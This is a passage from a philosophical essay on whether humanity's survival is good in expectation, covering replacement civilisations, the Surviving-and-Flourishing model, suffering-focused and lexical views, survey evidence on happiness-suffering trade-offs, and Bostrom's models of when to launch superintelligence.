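
The average is −3.75. With the option to stop, good agents turn the −10 into 0, which raises the average by 2.5 to −1.25, so survival is still bad in expectation. If indifferent agents could also be relied on to stop, all three negative numbers would become 0 and the average would be +25, which is 28.75 above the original.

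The option is worth more to someone who trusts the agents and doubts only their own values. If the agents are certain to be good, the option raises the average from 45 to 50. But even good agents would have to stop every group among them from leaving, because settlers who had already reached other stars might be impossible to call back.

Pessimists may have a better reason to support some work on extinction risk. Rozendal points out that reducing the sources of extinction risk also prevents catastrophes that humanity would survive, and that these would probably make the long-term future worse. Survivors of a nuclear war might have crueller values, for example, or develop AI in a desperate arms race. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that this benefit is about half as large as the long-run benefit of preventing extinction. But the benefit depends on the method. Althaus and Gloor note that a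 disaster shelter helps people survive a catastrophe without preventing it, so it may make a badly rebuilt world more likely.

### What might replace humanity

So far, extinction has scored 0. If another civilisation would take our place, we should compare our future with that one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz write the value of preventing extinction as:

value of human future − (chance of replacement × value of replacement's future)

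They assume that a replacement for humanity would have a lower ratio of good to bad than humanity, because our considered values probably depend partly on our being human. In the next table, I is the good in the human future and II is the bad. The replacement has half our ratio of good to bad and a 50% chance of arising.

| I | II | Human future | Replacement's future | Value of extinction | Value of preventing it |
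|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | +6 | +3.3 | +1.7 | +4.3 |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | −5 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | −2.5 (half the size) | −1.25 | −0.75 |

The optimist in the first row now has less reason to prevent extinction, though still a strong one. The pessimist in the second row now wants humanity to survive, because extinction would probably lead to something worse. The pessimist prefers extinction again in the third row, where the replacement's future is half as large. That reduction is quite likely, since a new species might need many millions of years to evolve and could then reach less of space. In general, a pessimist should want humanity to survive only if the replacement's future would be more than 1/*chance* times as bad as ours, which here means more than twice as bad.

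The assumption that others would do worse is also open to question. Humans have extended their concern from tribes to strangers and partly to animals, but they also invented factory farming. We know of only one civilisation, so we can't tell whether we are kinder than average.

Aliens reduce the value of our survival even if they are no worse than we are. Forethought gives a formula for this. Suppose the best feasible human future is worth 100 and we expect one worth 10. Without us, aliens would use half of our resources, and use them as well as we would. If we survive, we split that half with them evenly. Our survival then displaces 10 × 0.5 / 2 = 2.5 of alien value, so it adds 7.5 on balance. The most it could add is 97.5, so the expected share of the best feasible value falls from 10% to 7.7%.

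The chance of replacement became a central issue in March 2025, when users of the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate. They discussed whether additional work would do more good by making the extinction of all intelligent life originating on Earth less likely or by improving the futures in which such life survives (EA Forum, *Existential Choices Debate Week*). In a written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Moorhouse put the chance of such an extinction this century at much less than 1%, because he struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that the AI itself would not survive. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at 1–5%. He had in mind an event that killed humans and most other mammals, after which no technological species evolved again.

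The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thought that last condition was fairly likely to hold. He doubted that evolution tends to produce cultures that accumulate technology, so a pandemic that killed only humans might end intelligent life on Earth for good. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, gave a 90% chance that misaligned AI would wipe out the biosphere this century if nobody enforced a moratorium. He didn't think the AI itself would matter morally.

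Much of the difference between the 1% and 90% figures comes from whether a surviving AI counts as a survivor. The value of the future depends more on whether that AI would fill space with unfeeling machinery or with suffering minds. Preventing a future full of suffering minds would be worth more than preventing an ordinary extinction.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill's earlier example multiplied an 80% chance of survival by a future 10% as good as it could be. Forethought's model calls the first number Surviving (S), the probability that nothing happens this century to lock in a future worth almost nothing. It calls the second Flourishing (F). The expected value of the future is then approximately:

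S × F

With those figures, adding one percentage point to S gains 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. Adding one point to F gains 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008, or eight times as much.

Forethought prefers to compare equal proportional cuts in what is missing. S falls short of its maximum by 20 points and F by 90. Closing 1% of each gap gives:

- Surviving: 0.002 × 0.10 = 0.0002
- Flourishing: 0.80 × 0.009 = 0.0072

The second gain is 36 times as large as the first. With other plausible inputs, Forethought gets ratios from 1.9 to 9,801. These ratios measure the size of the problem, not how easy it is to solve. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel.

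One possible explanation for F being as low as 10% is Moorhouse and MacAskill's suggestion that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that one serious flaw can ruin it. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. Only the top 0.1% of futures score above about 0.48. The model helps explain why futures might be disappointing, but we can't use it to estimate the chance of a future worse than extinction, because every future in it scores above 0.

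The same limitation affects the advice drawn from S × F, because Forethought assumes F is positive. With F at −10%, raising S does harm, but adding a percentage point to F still raises S × F by 0.008. Raising humanity's chance of survival is therefore good only if F is positive, while improving the future is good either way.

A positive average F isn't quite enough either, because the futures we save by preventing catastrophes may be worse than average. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The badly run world has 95% of the risk, so a catastrophe we prevent would probably have happened there. The future we save is then worth only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9% on average, compared with the overall average of 10%.

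If F in the badly run world falls from 1% to −1%, average F is still 9%, but the future we save is worth 0.95 × (−1%) + 0.05 × 19% = 0. If F in that world is any lower, preventing catastrophes does harm on average. So work on extinction risk does good on average only if the future is good in the worlds where that work makes the difference, which is a stronger condition than the future being good overall.

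Whether anyone can raise F is a separate question. In the 2025 discussion, Mogensen worried that improvements to values and institutions would fade over time, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill replied that some values or institutions are more likely to become locked in this century than humanity is to go extinct, perhaps because AI enforces them. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely as such lock-in.

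In early 2026, Tremlett invited the Forum's users to choose another debate topic (*Vote on our next debate week*, 2026). The topic discussed in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* was whether AI that goes well for humans will go well for everyone, which one participant described as a narrower version of the 2025 question. This question is a good test of the assumption that F is positive, because animals or digital minds could fare badly enough to make the total negative even if humans got everything they hoped for from AI.

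### A point of extinction risk against a point of suffering risk

To compare the two kinds of work, we assume a 20% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, we assume, as in the first example, a 50% chance of a good future worth 1 and a 1% chance of a bad one worth −*k*. The expected value of survival is then 0.5 − 0.01*k*.

Removing one percentage point of extinction risk gains 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.01k). Turning one percentage point of suffering futures into empty ones gains 0.01k. Because the total suffering risk is only 0.8 of a point (1% of 80%), we also compare cutting each risk by a tenth, which removes two points of extinction risk and 0.08 of a point of suffering risk. The gains below are in hundredths of the value of the good future.

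| Exchange rate *k* | One point less extinction | One point less suffering future | A tenth less extinction | A tenth less suffering future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.49 | +1 | +0.98 | +0.08 |
| 10 | +0.40 | +10 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| 50 | 0 | +50 | 0 | +4 |
| 100 | −0.50 | +100 | −1 | +8 |

Removing one percentage point of suffering risk does more good than removing one of extinction risk at every exchange rate in the table, because it always prevents the worst outcome. Removing a point of extinction risk leads to a mixture of futures, about half of them worth little. If both risks are cut by the same proportion, reducing extinction risk takes priority for anyone with an exchange rate below 10. At rates between 10 and 50, survival is still good in expectation, but reducing suffering risk does more good.

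These comparisons do not account for cost. The Sentience Institute observes that prioritizing extinction risk depends on the expected value of survival being *highly* positive, and the middle rows show why a slightly positive value may not be enough.

### Adding the good and the bad together or apart

The sums above all treat value as proportional to the amount of good minus the amount of bad. Some philosophers think value has an upper limit, so beyond some point, additional happy people add less and less. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that it then matters whether we subtract the bad before or after applying the limit.

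Suppose *x* units of good are worth x/(x + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and that *x* units of bad subtract the same amount. Compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad against one with 5 of good and none of bad:

- Subtracting first, the futures contain 9 and 5 net units, worth 0.90 and 0.83. The first is better.
- Applying the limit first, the futures are worth 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and 0.83. The second is much better.

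Both methods have strange results. If we subtract first, a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness cancel out, and adding one happy solar system turns a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one. If we apply the limit to each side separately, a single star system of misery can spoil a future in which every other star system is happy. MacAskill puts the number of stars we could affect at about 10²², and no civilisation is likely to keep all of them free of misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the second method more natural, but neither looks like a safe basis for deciding whether humanity should survive.

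It may also be wrong to set any limit on how bad a future can be. However terrible a future is, doubling the number of victims seems to make it much worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare three views using illustrative scores, with extinction set at 0 on each. Their "common-sense utopia" has about 100 billion happy people alive at any time, in or near our solar system.

| View | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Worst feasible future |
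|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1 | 0.0001 | −1 |
| Limits on good and bad | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Limit on good only | 1 | 0.8 | −10,000 |

They then imagine a cautious plan and an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If the near-best future scores 1 and the dystopia is the worst feasible future, the cautious plan is worth 0.05 on the view with no limits and 0.77 on the other two. The ambitious plan is worth 0.6 on the first two views and about −999 on the third.

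On that third view, even an otherwise excellent future may not be worth the risk, because a one-in-20,000 chance of the worst feasible future is enough to cancel out the value of a 50% chance of the best.

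## How much happiness outweighs how much suffering

We can't determine how much happiness should outweigh a given amount of suffering by forecasting the future. Total utilitarians have to make this judgment too, even though they add up welfare one to one, because they must first put happiness and suffering on a common scale and decide how far below zero a bad life falls.

### Intensity and moral weight

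If 1,001 people were created, 1,000 of them happy and one living in torment, the total value would depend on how the tormented life is scored. With each happy life at +1, the total is +999 if the tormented life scores −1, +900 if it scores −100, and −1,000 if it scores −2,000. A total utilitarian could accept any of these scores, because all of them put the happy lives above zero and the tormented life below it.

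One way to set the scale is to ask what trade-off someone who had lived through both happiness and suffering would accept. If she thought 100 happy days exactly made up for one day of torment, a life of torment would score −100 on a scale where an equally long happy life scores 1. The interviews behind QALY weights work roughly like this, although their design limits how low a weight can go.

People who want the score to be very low may believe that extreme pain is more intense than any pleasure, which is a claim about minds. Or they may believe that suffering counts for more than happiness of equal intensity, which is a moral claim. These claims are easy to confuse because they can produce the same number. Suppose Clara thinks torment is 100 times as intense as ordinary happiness and gives equal intensities equal weight. David thinks torment is only 10 times as intense, but that suffering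 counts 10 times as much as happiness of the same intensity. Both score the tormented life −100.

They would disagree if somebody designed minds whose bliss was as intense as torment. Clara would think one blissful life made up for one tormented life, while David would want ten. So a limit on how much pleasure evolved animals can feel may not matter much in a future of designed minds, but a moral asymmetry would still apply.

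### The main views applied to the example

Keep the happy lives at +1 and the tormented life at −100, and assume that none of these people exists yet.

Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally, so they get a total of +900. Others give suffering extra weight before adding. The total is still positive if suffering counts three times as much as happiness, reaches zero at ten times, and is negative beyond that. Giving bad lives extra weight is a form of prioritarianism. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) defines prioritarianism as adding up welfare after adjusting it so that a given gain never counts for less when it goes to someone worse off.

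Strict negative utilitarians count only suffering. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who thinks we should all agree to minimise conscious suffering whenever possible, whatever our other goals. Several arguments lead to views like this. Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) devotes one chapter to happiness as the absence of suffering and another to the claim that creating happiness is wrong if doing so causes suffering. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) denies that positive well-being exists. When he examines his own best moments, including major accomplishments, he mainly finds relief. He accepts that others describe their experiences differently and doesn't know how to settle the disagreement.

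An intermediate view is lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. According to *Negative utilitarianism*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, supporters of this view think that enough happiness can outweigh most suffering, but that no amount can outweigh suffering beyond some point. If the tormented life is past that point, neither 1,000 happy lives nor a trillion can outweigh it.

The Asymmetry is the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". One defence starts from the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. A person who is never born doesn't miss out on a happy life, so creating that life isn't better for anyone. To explain why creating a miserable life is bad, defenders must add that being created can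 still be worse for the person who lives it.

Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount *c* from every life before adding:

V = (average welfare − *c*) × number of people

If *c* is 0.5, the happy lives contribute 500 and the tormented one −100.5.

| View | Score of the 1,001 lives | Better than creating nobody? |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 1,000 − 100 = +900 | Yes |
| Suffering counts 3 times | 1,000 − 300 = +700 | Yes |
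| Suffering counts 20 times | 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000 | No |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | −100 | No |
| Lexical threshold, with torment beyond it | No single number | No, however many lives are happy |
| The Asymmetry | 0 − 100 = −100 | No |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 500 − 100.5 = +399.5 | Yes |
| Critical level of 0.9 | 100 − 100.9 = −0.9 | No |

The Asymmetry gives the same answer here as strict negative utilitarianism, but only because everyone in the example is new. If the 1,000 happy people already existed, a supporter of the Asymmetry could care a great deal about keeping them happy.

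### How people answer in surveys

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world. The average answer among 474 people was about 75%, or three happy people for each unhappy one. Participants gave almost the same answer when everyone in the world had some of both experiences and they were asked what percentage of the time would have to be happy.

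Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so another experiment, with 278 people, tried to remove that difference. It compared mild happiness with mild suffering, and participants had to accept that the two were equally intense, so that someone who had an hour of each would call the whole experience neutral. On average, they still wanted about 61% happiness, or roughly 1.5 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. This is the best evidence that people give suffering extra moral weight. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, so a large minority weighed the two almost equally.

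A third experiment, with 356 people, varied the intensity. Participants saw a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, and answered for one of four combinations. If we take the scale at face value, we can turn each average answer into an exchange rate:

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share that must be happy | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme (+100) | Extreme (−100) | 72% | 2.6 |
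| Mild (+1) | Mild (−1) | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild (+1) | Extreme (−100) | 82% | 0.05 |
| Extreme (+100) | Mild (−1) | 62% | 160 |

Nobody could hold all four of these rates on reflection. Someone who weighed the units equally would require about 99% in the third row and 1% in the fourth. The participants seem mostly to have counted people and adjusted a little for intensity. Their answers are decent evidence that people lean towards avoiding suffering, but don't do much to support any particular exchange rate.

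The lean disappeared when people were asked about adding a person. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people how much better or worse one more person would make a world of a million neutral lives, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average and adding an extremely unhappy one 3.08, about equally far from the midpoint of 4. So the participants, on average, didn't accept the Asymmetry. Caviola and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by the economist Dean Spears, in which only 15% of people thought a child's future suffering, but not its future happiness, was relevant to a couple's decision to have it.

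People are much less willing to trade when they have to cause the suffering. In a pilot study that Caviola and colleagues describe, the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused to press it. The least anyone would accept was 800 minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure went to more people instead of lasting longer, all but one said that no number of people would be enough.

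The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* concludes from the Caviola experiments that the public's views, on average, support giving priority to preventing futures with many miserable beings. A rate of 1.5 or 3 seems too low to justify that priority by itself if good futures are much more likely than bad ones. The priority would then have to depend mostly on how large the bad futures are, or on how easily we can prevent them.

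The same participants thought it better to add suffering people to an even more miserable world, as long as this raised average happiness. Few philosophers would defend that judgement, and people more strongly preferred the population with the better total when the researchers prompted them to reflect. This is another reason not to treat the survey averages as the correct rate.

### The argument that negative utilitarians should end the world

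A strict negative utilitarian prefers an empty planet to the 1,001 lives, and also to a paradise in which one person has one headache. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that negative utilitarianism implies that someone who could painlessly kill everyone should do so.

Knutsson answers that traditional utilitarians face the same kind of objection. Suppose our future contains 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Somebody could kill us all and replace us with beings whose future contains 1,100 units of happiness and 50 of suffering. The total would rise from 990 to 1,050, so a traditional utilitarian should approve. A negative utilitarian should object, because there would be five times as much suffering. Knutsson finds killing to prevent harm less objectionable than killing to make room for happier beings. We accept, for example, that a police officer may shoot a person who is about to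 kill someone else.

Both sides can say that killing everyone would hardly ever have the best results in practice, partly because whatever outlived or replaced humanity might suffer more. Knutsson notes that the technology most likely to kill everyone is advanced AI, which might create far more minds than it destroyed. Both sides can also say that people should develop characters that would never let them commit mass murder. He thinks this helps neither side, since on either view the killing would still be right whenever it had the best results.

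In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that many well-known counterexamples to the view have counterparts for classical utilitarians, but he offers new ones that he thinks do not. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* argues that these have counterparts too, and that the counterparts are worse.

Knutsson's answer seems to succeed against someone choosing between the two kinds of utilitarianism, but it doesn't help people who reject both because neither rules out killing everyone. It also leaves a problem that involves no violence. Calculating an expected value only requires us to rank outcomes, and it is very hard to believe that an empty planet is better than a paradise with one headache. Knutsson says his paper is mainly about the killing.

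Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to avoid the objection by changing what negative utilitarians minimise to the frustration of two needs, the need not to suffer and the need for autonomy. If helping some people would frustrate the needs of others, the theory gives no immediate answer and requires a fuller analysis. This removes the simple argument for killing everyone, but often leaves the theory unable to rank the options.

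### Suffering imposed for other people's benefit

Someone could accept a symmetrical exchange rate and still refuse to create the 1,001 people. Knutsson argues in his 2025 paper that it is especially wrong to expose someone, without their consent, to a risk of extreme suffering for another person's "pure benefit", meaning a benefit that doesn't reduce anything bad. He imagines driving an injured stranger to hospital. Hurrying slightly increases the danger to pedestrians, but this seems justified because the stranger may otherwise be in chronic pain for life. It would not be justified if the only purpose were to make somebody's pleasure more intense.

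On this view, the happy lives in the example are pure benefits, since nobody is worse off if they never begin. The tormented person has not agreed to the arrangement and gains nothing from it. Knutsson concludes that we should generally try to prevent extinction or create a flourishing future only in ways that don't increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

Taken strictly, the argument seems to rule out having children, because any child might suffer terribly and can't consent. Knutsson doesn't take it that strictly. He describes a moral hurdle that benefits to others can't clear simply by being larger. That is plausible, but it leaves open how high the hurdle is. Many of the benefits people hope for from the future, such as curing diseases, also aren't pure in his sense, because they prevent suffering.

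Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave, and some philosophers take this as evidence that no amount of happiness can outweigh such suffering. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) disagrees. He thinks readers are reacting to the way the city uses the child. If so, their reaction is about what we may do to people, and may be weak evidence about which outcomes are better. He imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country, and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering but would be lost in the effort to rescue her. In this case, he no longer feels that the happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld considered a similar case and still felt that the happiness was too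 little.

### An argument for a threshold

Although Mogensen doubts that Omelas supports a lexical threshold, he shows that one follows from two claims many people would accept:

- Enough tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
- However many good lives we add to the world, adding enough bad lives along with them makes the world worse overall. This is true even if the bad lives are only slightly bad.

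The proof also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice don't change which option is better. Suppose that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of "drab" lives, meaning lives that are almost worth living.

1. Imagine that one tortured life were no worse than some number of drab lives, say a million. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than two million drab ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten million billion. This contradicts what we supposed, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of drab lives.
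2. Take the 1,000 happy lives and add drab lives until the whole group is worse than nobody. The second claim guarantees that this will happen at some point.
3. Replace all the drab lives with one tortured life. By step 1, this makes things worse still, so 1,000 happy lives and one tortured life are worse than nobody.

The same steps work for a trillion happy lives. Mogensen doesn't recommend the conclusion, which seems to imply that extinction would be better than almost any realistic future, since someone will almost certainly have a tortured life. One could set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever suffer that much, but then the view would hardly affect any decision.

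Giving up the assumption that all populations are comparable doesn't help much, because we could still prove that some fixed number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any amount of happiness. Mogensen cites Newberry's figure of 10²⁸ expected future lives. Ten billion is a billionth of a billionth of that number.

Of the two claims, a total utilitarian rejects the one about torture. If a drab life scores −0.001, 100,001 drab lives are together worse than one tortured life at −100. In the general version, which philosophers call the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, enough drab lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony.

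Someone who rejects the other claim must think that some lives are so good that no number of drab lives can outweigh them. One way to defend this view is to give each life two scores, one for what is deeply important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for minor pleasures and pains. We total each kind of score separately and compare the minor totals only when the important ones tie. An excellent life might score (1, 0) and a drab one (0, −1). One excellent life and a trillion drab ones then score (1, −1,000,000,000,000), which still ranks above (0, 0).

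How much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering could determine whether the world today is good on balance. There are about 10,000 trillion ants and 20 billion chickens. If their lives are slightly bad, they could outweigh all human happiness when added up in the usual way, but not under the two-score method. Mogensen thinks the lives of chickens raised for meat may be only slightly bad, if they are bad at all. Knutsson reports that on a scale from −10 to 10, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood rated these chickens' lives +3, while the animal welfare expert Sara Shields rated them −8.

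### The sequence argument

The main objection to a threshold is that it makes a tiny difference in pain infinitely important. A forum post, also called *Against negative utilitarianism*, sets the threshold at 10,000 units of pain. One person suffering 10,001 units would then be worse than any number of people suffering 9,999, even though nobody could tell the two pains apart.

Without a threshold, we can move in small steps from one person in agony to a vast number with mild headaches. At each step the pain is slightly weaker but many more people have it, so the new situation seems worse. If every step makes things worse, the headaches are worse than the agony. A defender of the threshold might say it has no sharp boundary. The post replies that at least one step must still fail, and the lack of a sharp boundary only makes it harder to say which.

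In *A dilemma for lexical and Archimedean views in population axiology*, Thornley argues that this kind of objection is weaker than it looks. Lexical views do imply either that some life is better than any number of slightly worse ones or that a great many populations can't be compared. But he thinks Archimedean views, on which large enough numbers can always compensate, face an analogous dilemma. Total utilitarians, for instance, can also end up with a sharp line, because on their view one life at welfare level +0.001 is better than any number of lives at −0.001. That line separates good lives from bad ones, though, so it seems easier to accept than a pain threshold, which separates two terrible experiences that are almost identical.

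Lexical views also have odd implications under uncertainty. If no amount of happiness can outweigh one tortured life, it isn't clear why happiness should outweigh a one-in-a-trillion chance of such a life, and almost any action carries a chance of that size.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view has a well-known problem of its own. Ten billion people at +1 have the same total welfare as ten trillion people at +0.001, whose lives are barely worth living. If one more person at +0.001 is added to the larger population, the total view ranks it as better. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Baker (2025) writes in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies* that lexical views are popular partly because they can avoid both this conclusion and its negative counterpart.

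Critical-level utilitarians avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by giving barely good lives a negative score. But with a critical level of 0.5, a life at +0.1 contributes −0.4, so creating 252 people with such lives scores −100.8, while creating one person in torment at −100 scores −100.5. The view therefore implies that it is better to create the tormented person than 252 people who would be glad to be alive, which seems at least as repugnant.

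Another response is that the huge population and the happy one can't be precisely compared. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, argue that this avoids the conclusion but has serious drawbacks. It may be impossible to avoid the conclusion completely. *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion* (2019) proves that any ranking of populations that meets one of two basic conditions leads to some version of the conclusion once we include cases where other people exist whom the choice doesn't affect. If every view has repugnant cases, the Repugnant Conclusion is a weak reason to abandon the total view in particular.

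### Averages in a large universe

All the views in the table except the lexical one are additive, meaning that each life contributes to the total independently of the others. Average utilitarianism isn't additive, because whether a new life raises the average depends on how well off everyone else is. It might seem to avoid astronomical stakes, since a larger population doesn't by itself raise the average.

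Tarsney and Thomas show that this changes when we include beings our choices don't affect. They start with ten billion people at a welfare level of 1. We can raise all of them to 2, or create new people at 1.5. An average utilitarian prefers to raise the existing people, however many new people we could create, because that brings the average to 2, while adding people at 1.5 would always leave it below 1.5.

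Now suppose there are also 30 billion beings elsewhere whose average welfare is 0, and that we could create ten billion new people:

- Raising the existing people gives a total of 20 billion across 40 billion beings, an average of 0.5.
- Creating the new people gives a total of 25 billion across 50 billion beings, also an average of 0.5.

With any more beings in the background, the average utilitarian prefers to create the new people, as a total utilitarian would. In general, if the background population has average welfare *c*, adding *n* people with average welfare *x* to *N* others changes the overall average by:

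n(x − c) / (N + n)

When *N* is very large, the denominator is almost the same whatever we do, so the best choice is the one with the highest n(x − c). This is critical-level utilitarianism with the background average as the critical level. The 1,001 lives average about 0.9, so an average utilitarian would create them only if the background average is below that.

The real background is much larger than 30 billion. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming that 100 billion were alive at any time and a tenth died each year. That is more than the 10¹⁷ or so people who would live if humanity kept its present size for another billion years. Counting each mouse as a fiftieth of a person would reduce the total to about 10¹⁶. A civilisation that settled space could be far larger than any of these figures, but most of the universe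 is beyond our reach, and other civilisations there could add to the background.

An average utilitarian might count only the people our choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that people who did this would work against each other. In their example, Alice chooses first. She can create one person at welfare 0, who will be gone when Bob chooses, or one person at −1, who will live later. Bob then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Alice creates the person at 0, Bob ignores them and creates the one at 6, so the average by Alice's count is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob gets a higher average by creating the three at 5, and Alice's average is 3.5. So Alice creates a miserable person to influence Bob, although both would prefer the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

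Several other views become additive in the same way. Views on which extra lives matter less as the population grows also approach a critical-level view, and many egalitarian views approach prioritarianism. An exception is a view that gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the next worse-off person. When the background population is large, its supporters would often prefer a tiny benefit to one person over an astronomical benefit to someone slightly better off.

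These results make the case for preventing extinction less dependent on total utilitarianism, but they don't show that survival is good. For an average utilitarian, survival is good only if future lives will be better than the background average, and nobody knows whether they will be. If most wild animals have had bad lives, the average could be so far below zero that even a future of slightly bad lives would raise it. If the universe is full of flourishing civilisations, a future of fairly good lives could lower the average.

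## When a risky technology lengthens the expected lives of people now alive

The disagreements about future people and how to weigh suffering don't affect the calculation if we consider only the life expectancy of people now alive. Bostrom makes this calculation for superintelligence in his 2026 paper. His models leave out future generations, all outcomes worse than death, and possibilities he calls "arcane", such as digital minds with moral status.

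### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, we launch superintelligence today or never. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years without it is roughly the gap between life expectancy at birth (about 73 worldwide) and the median age (a little over 30). At a constant 0.07% a year, the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, which gives his 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if:

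(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The break-even risk is the highest probability of catastrophe at which the technology still raises expected value. A 96% risk is below that level because a 4% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 56 years, which is more than the 40 expected without the technology.

The general version uses death rates and quality weights. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case, both above zero. At a constant death rate *m*, people live 1/*m* more years on average. Launching therefore gives (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ expected QALYs and never launching gives q₀/m₀, so launching is better if:

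x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

| Years left after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, the technology succeeds but people gain only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be hard to stop. The break-even risk is still one in three if quality of life stays the same. Few people would accept a one-in-three chance of dying today for the prospect of 20 extra years, which suggests that expected years don't capture everything they care about.

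### Waiting for a safer launch

A patient may put off an operation if surgeons are getting better at it. Bostrom's second model gives humanity the same option. Suppose a launch today would carry a risk p₀, and safety research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year. In continuous terms the risk declines at the rate r = −ln(1 − g), so after *t* years it is p₀e^(−rt). Meanwhile, people keep dying at the old rate. Expected remaining years, if the launch comes at time *t*, are:

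E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. To find the best time, we set the derivative to zero and cancel the common factors, which leaves:

p₀e^(−rt) = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Solving for *t* gives the best delay:

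t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this is zero or negative, the best time to launch is now. The left side of the first equation is the risk at launch, and the right side does not contain the initial risk, p₀. So however high the risk is at first, people should wait until it has fallen to the same fixed level.

If a 50% risk falls by 20% a year, then r = −ln(0.8) = 0.223. With m₀ = 1/40 = 0.025 and m₁ = 1/1,400 = 0.0007, the risk at launch should be 0.0243/0.248, or about 10%, which takes about 7.3 years to reach. Waiting that long gives a life expectancy of about 1,059 years, compared with 700 for launching today and 860 for waiting 20 years.

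The next table applies the formula to other cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 95% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | 16.9 years | 93% |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years | 69% |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 10.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3% |
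| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

(The figure of 31.4 corrects an error that a reader found in Bostrom's table.) The delays are longest when research moves at a moderate speed. If research is very fast, the danger is soon gone, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the technology becomes only a little safer.

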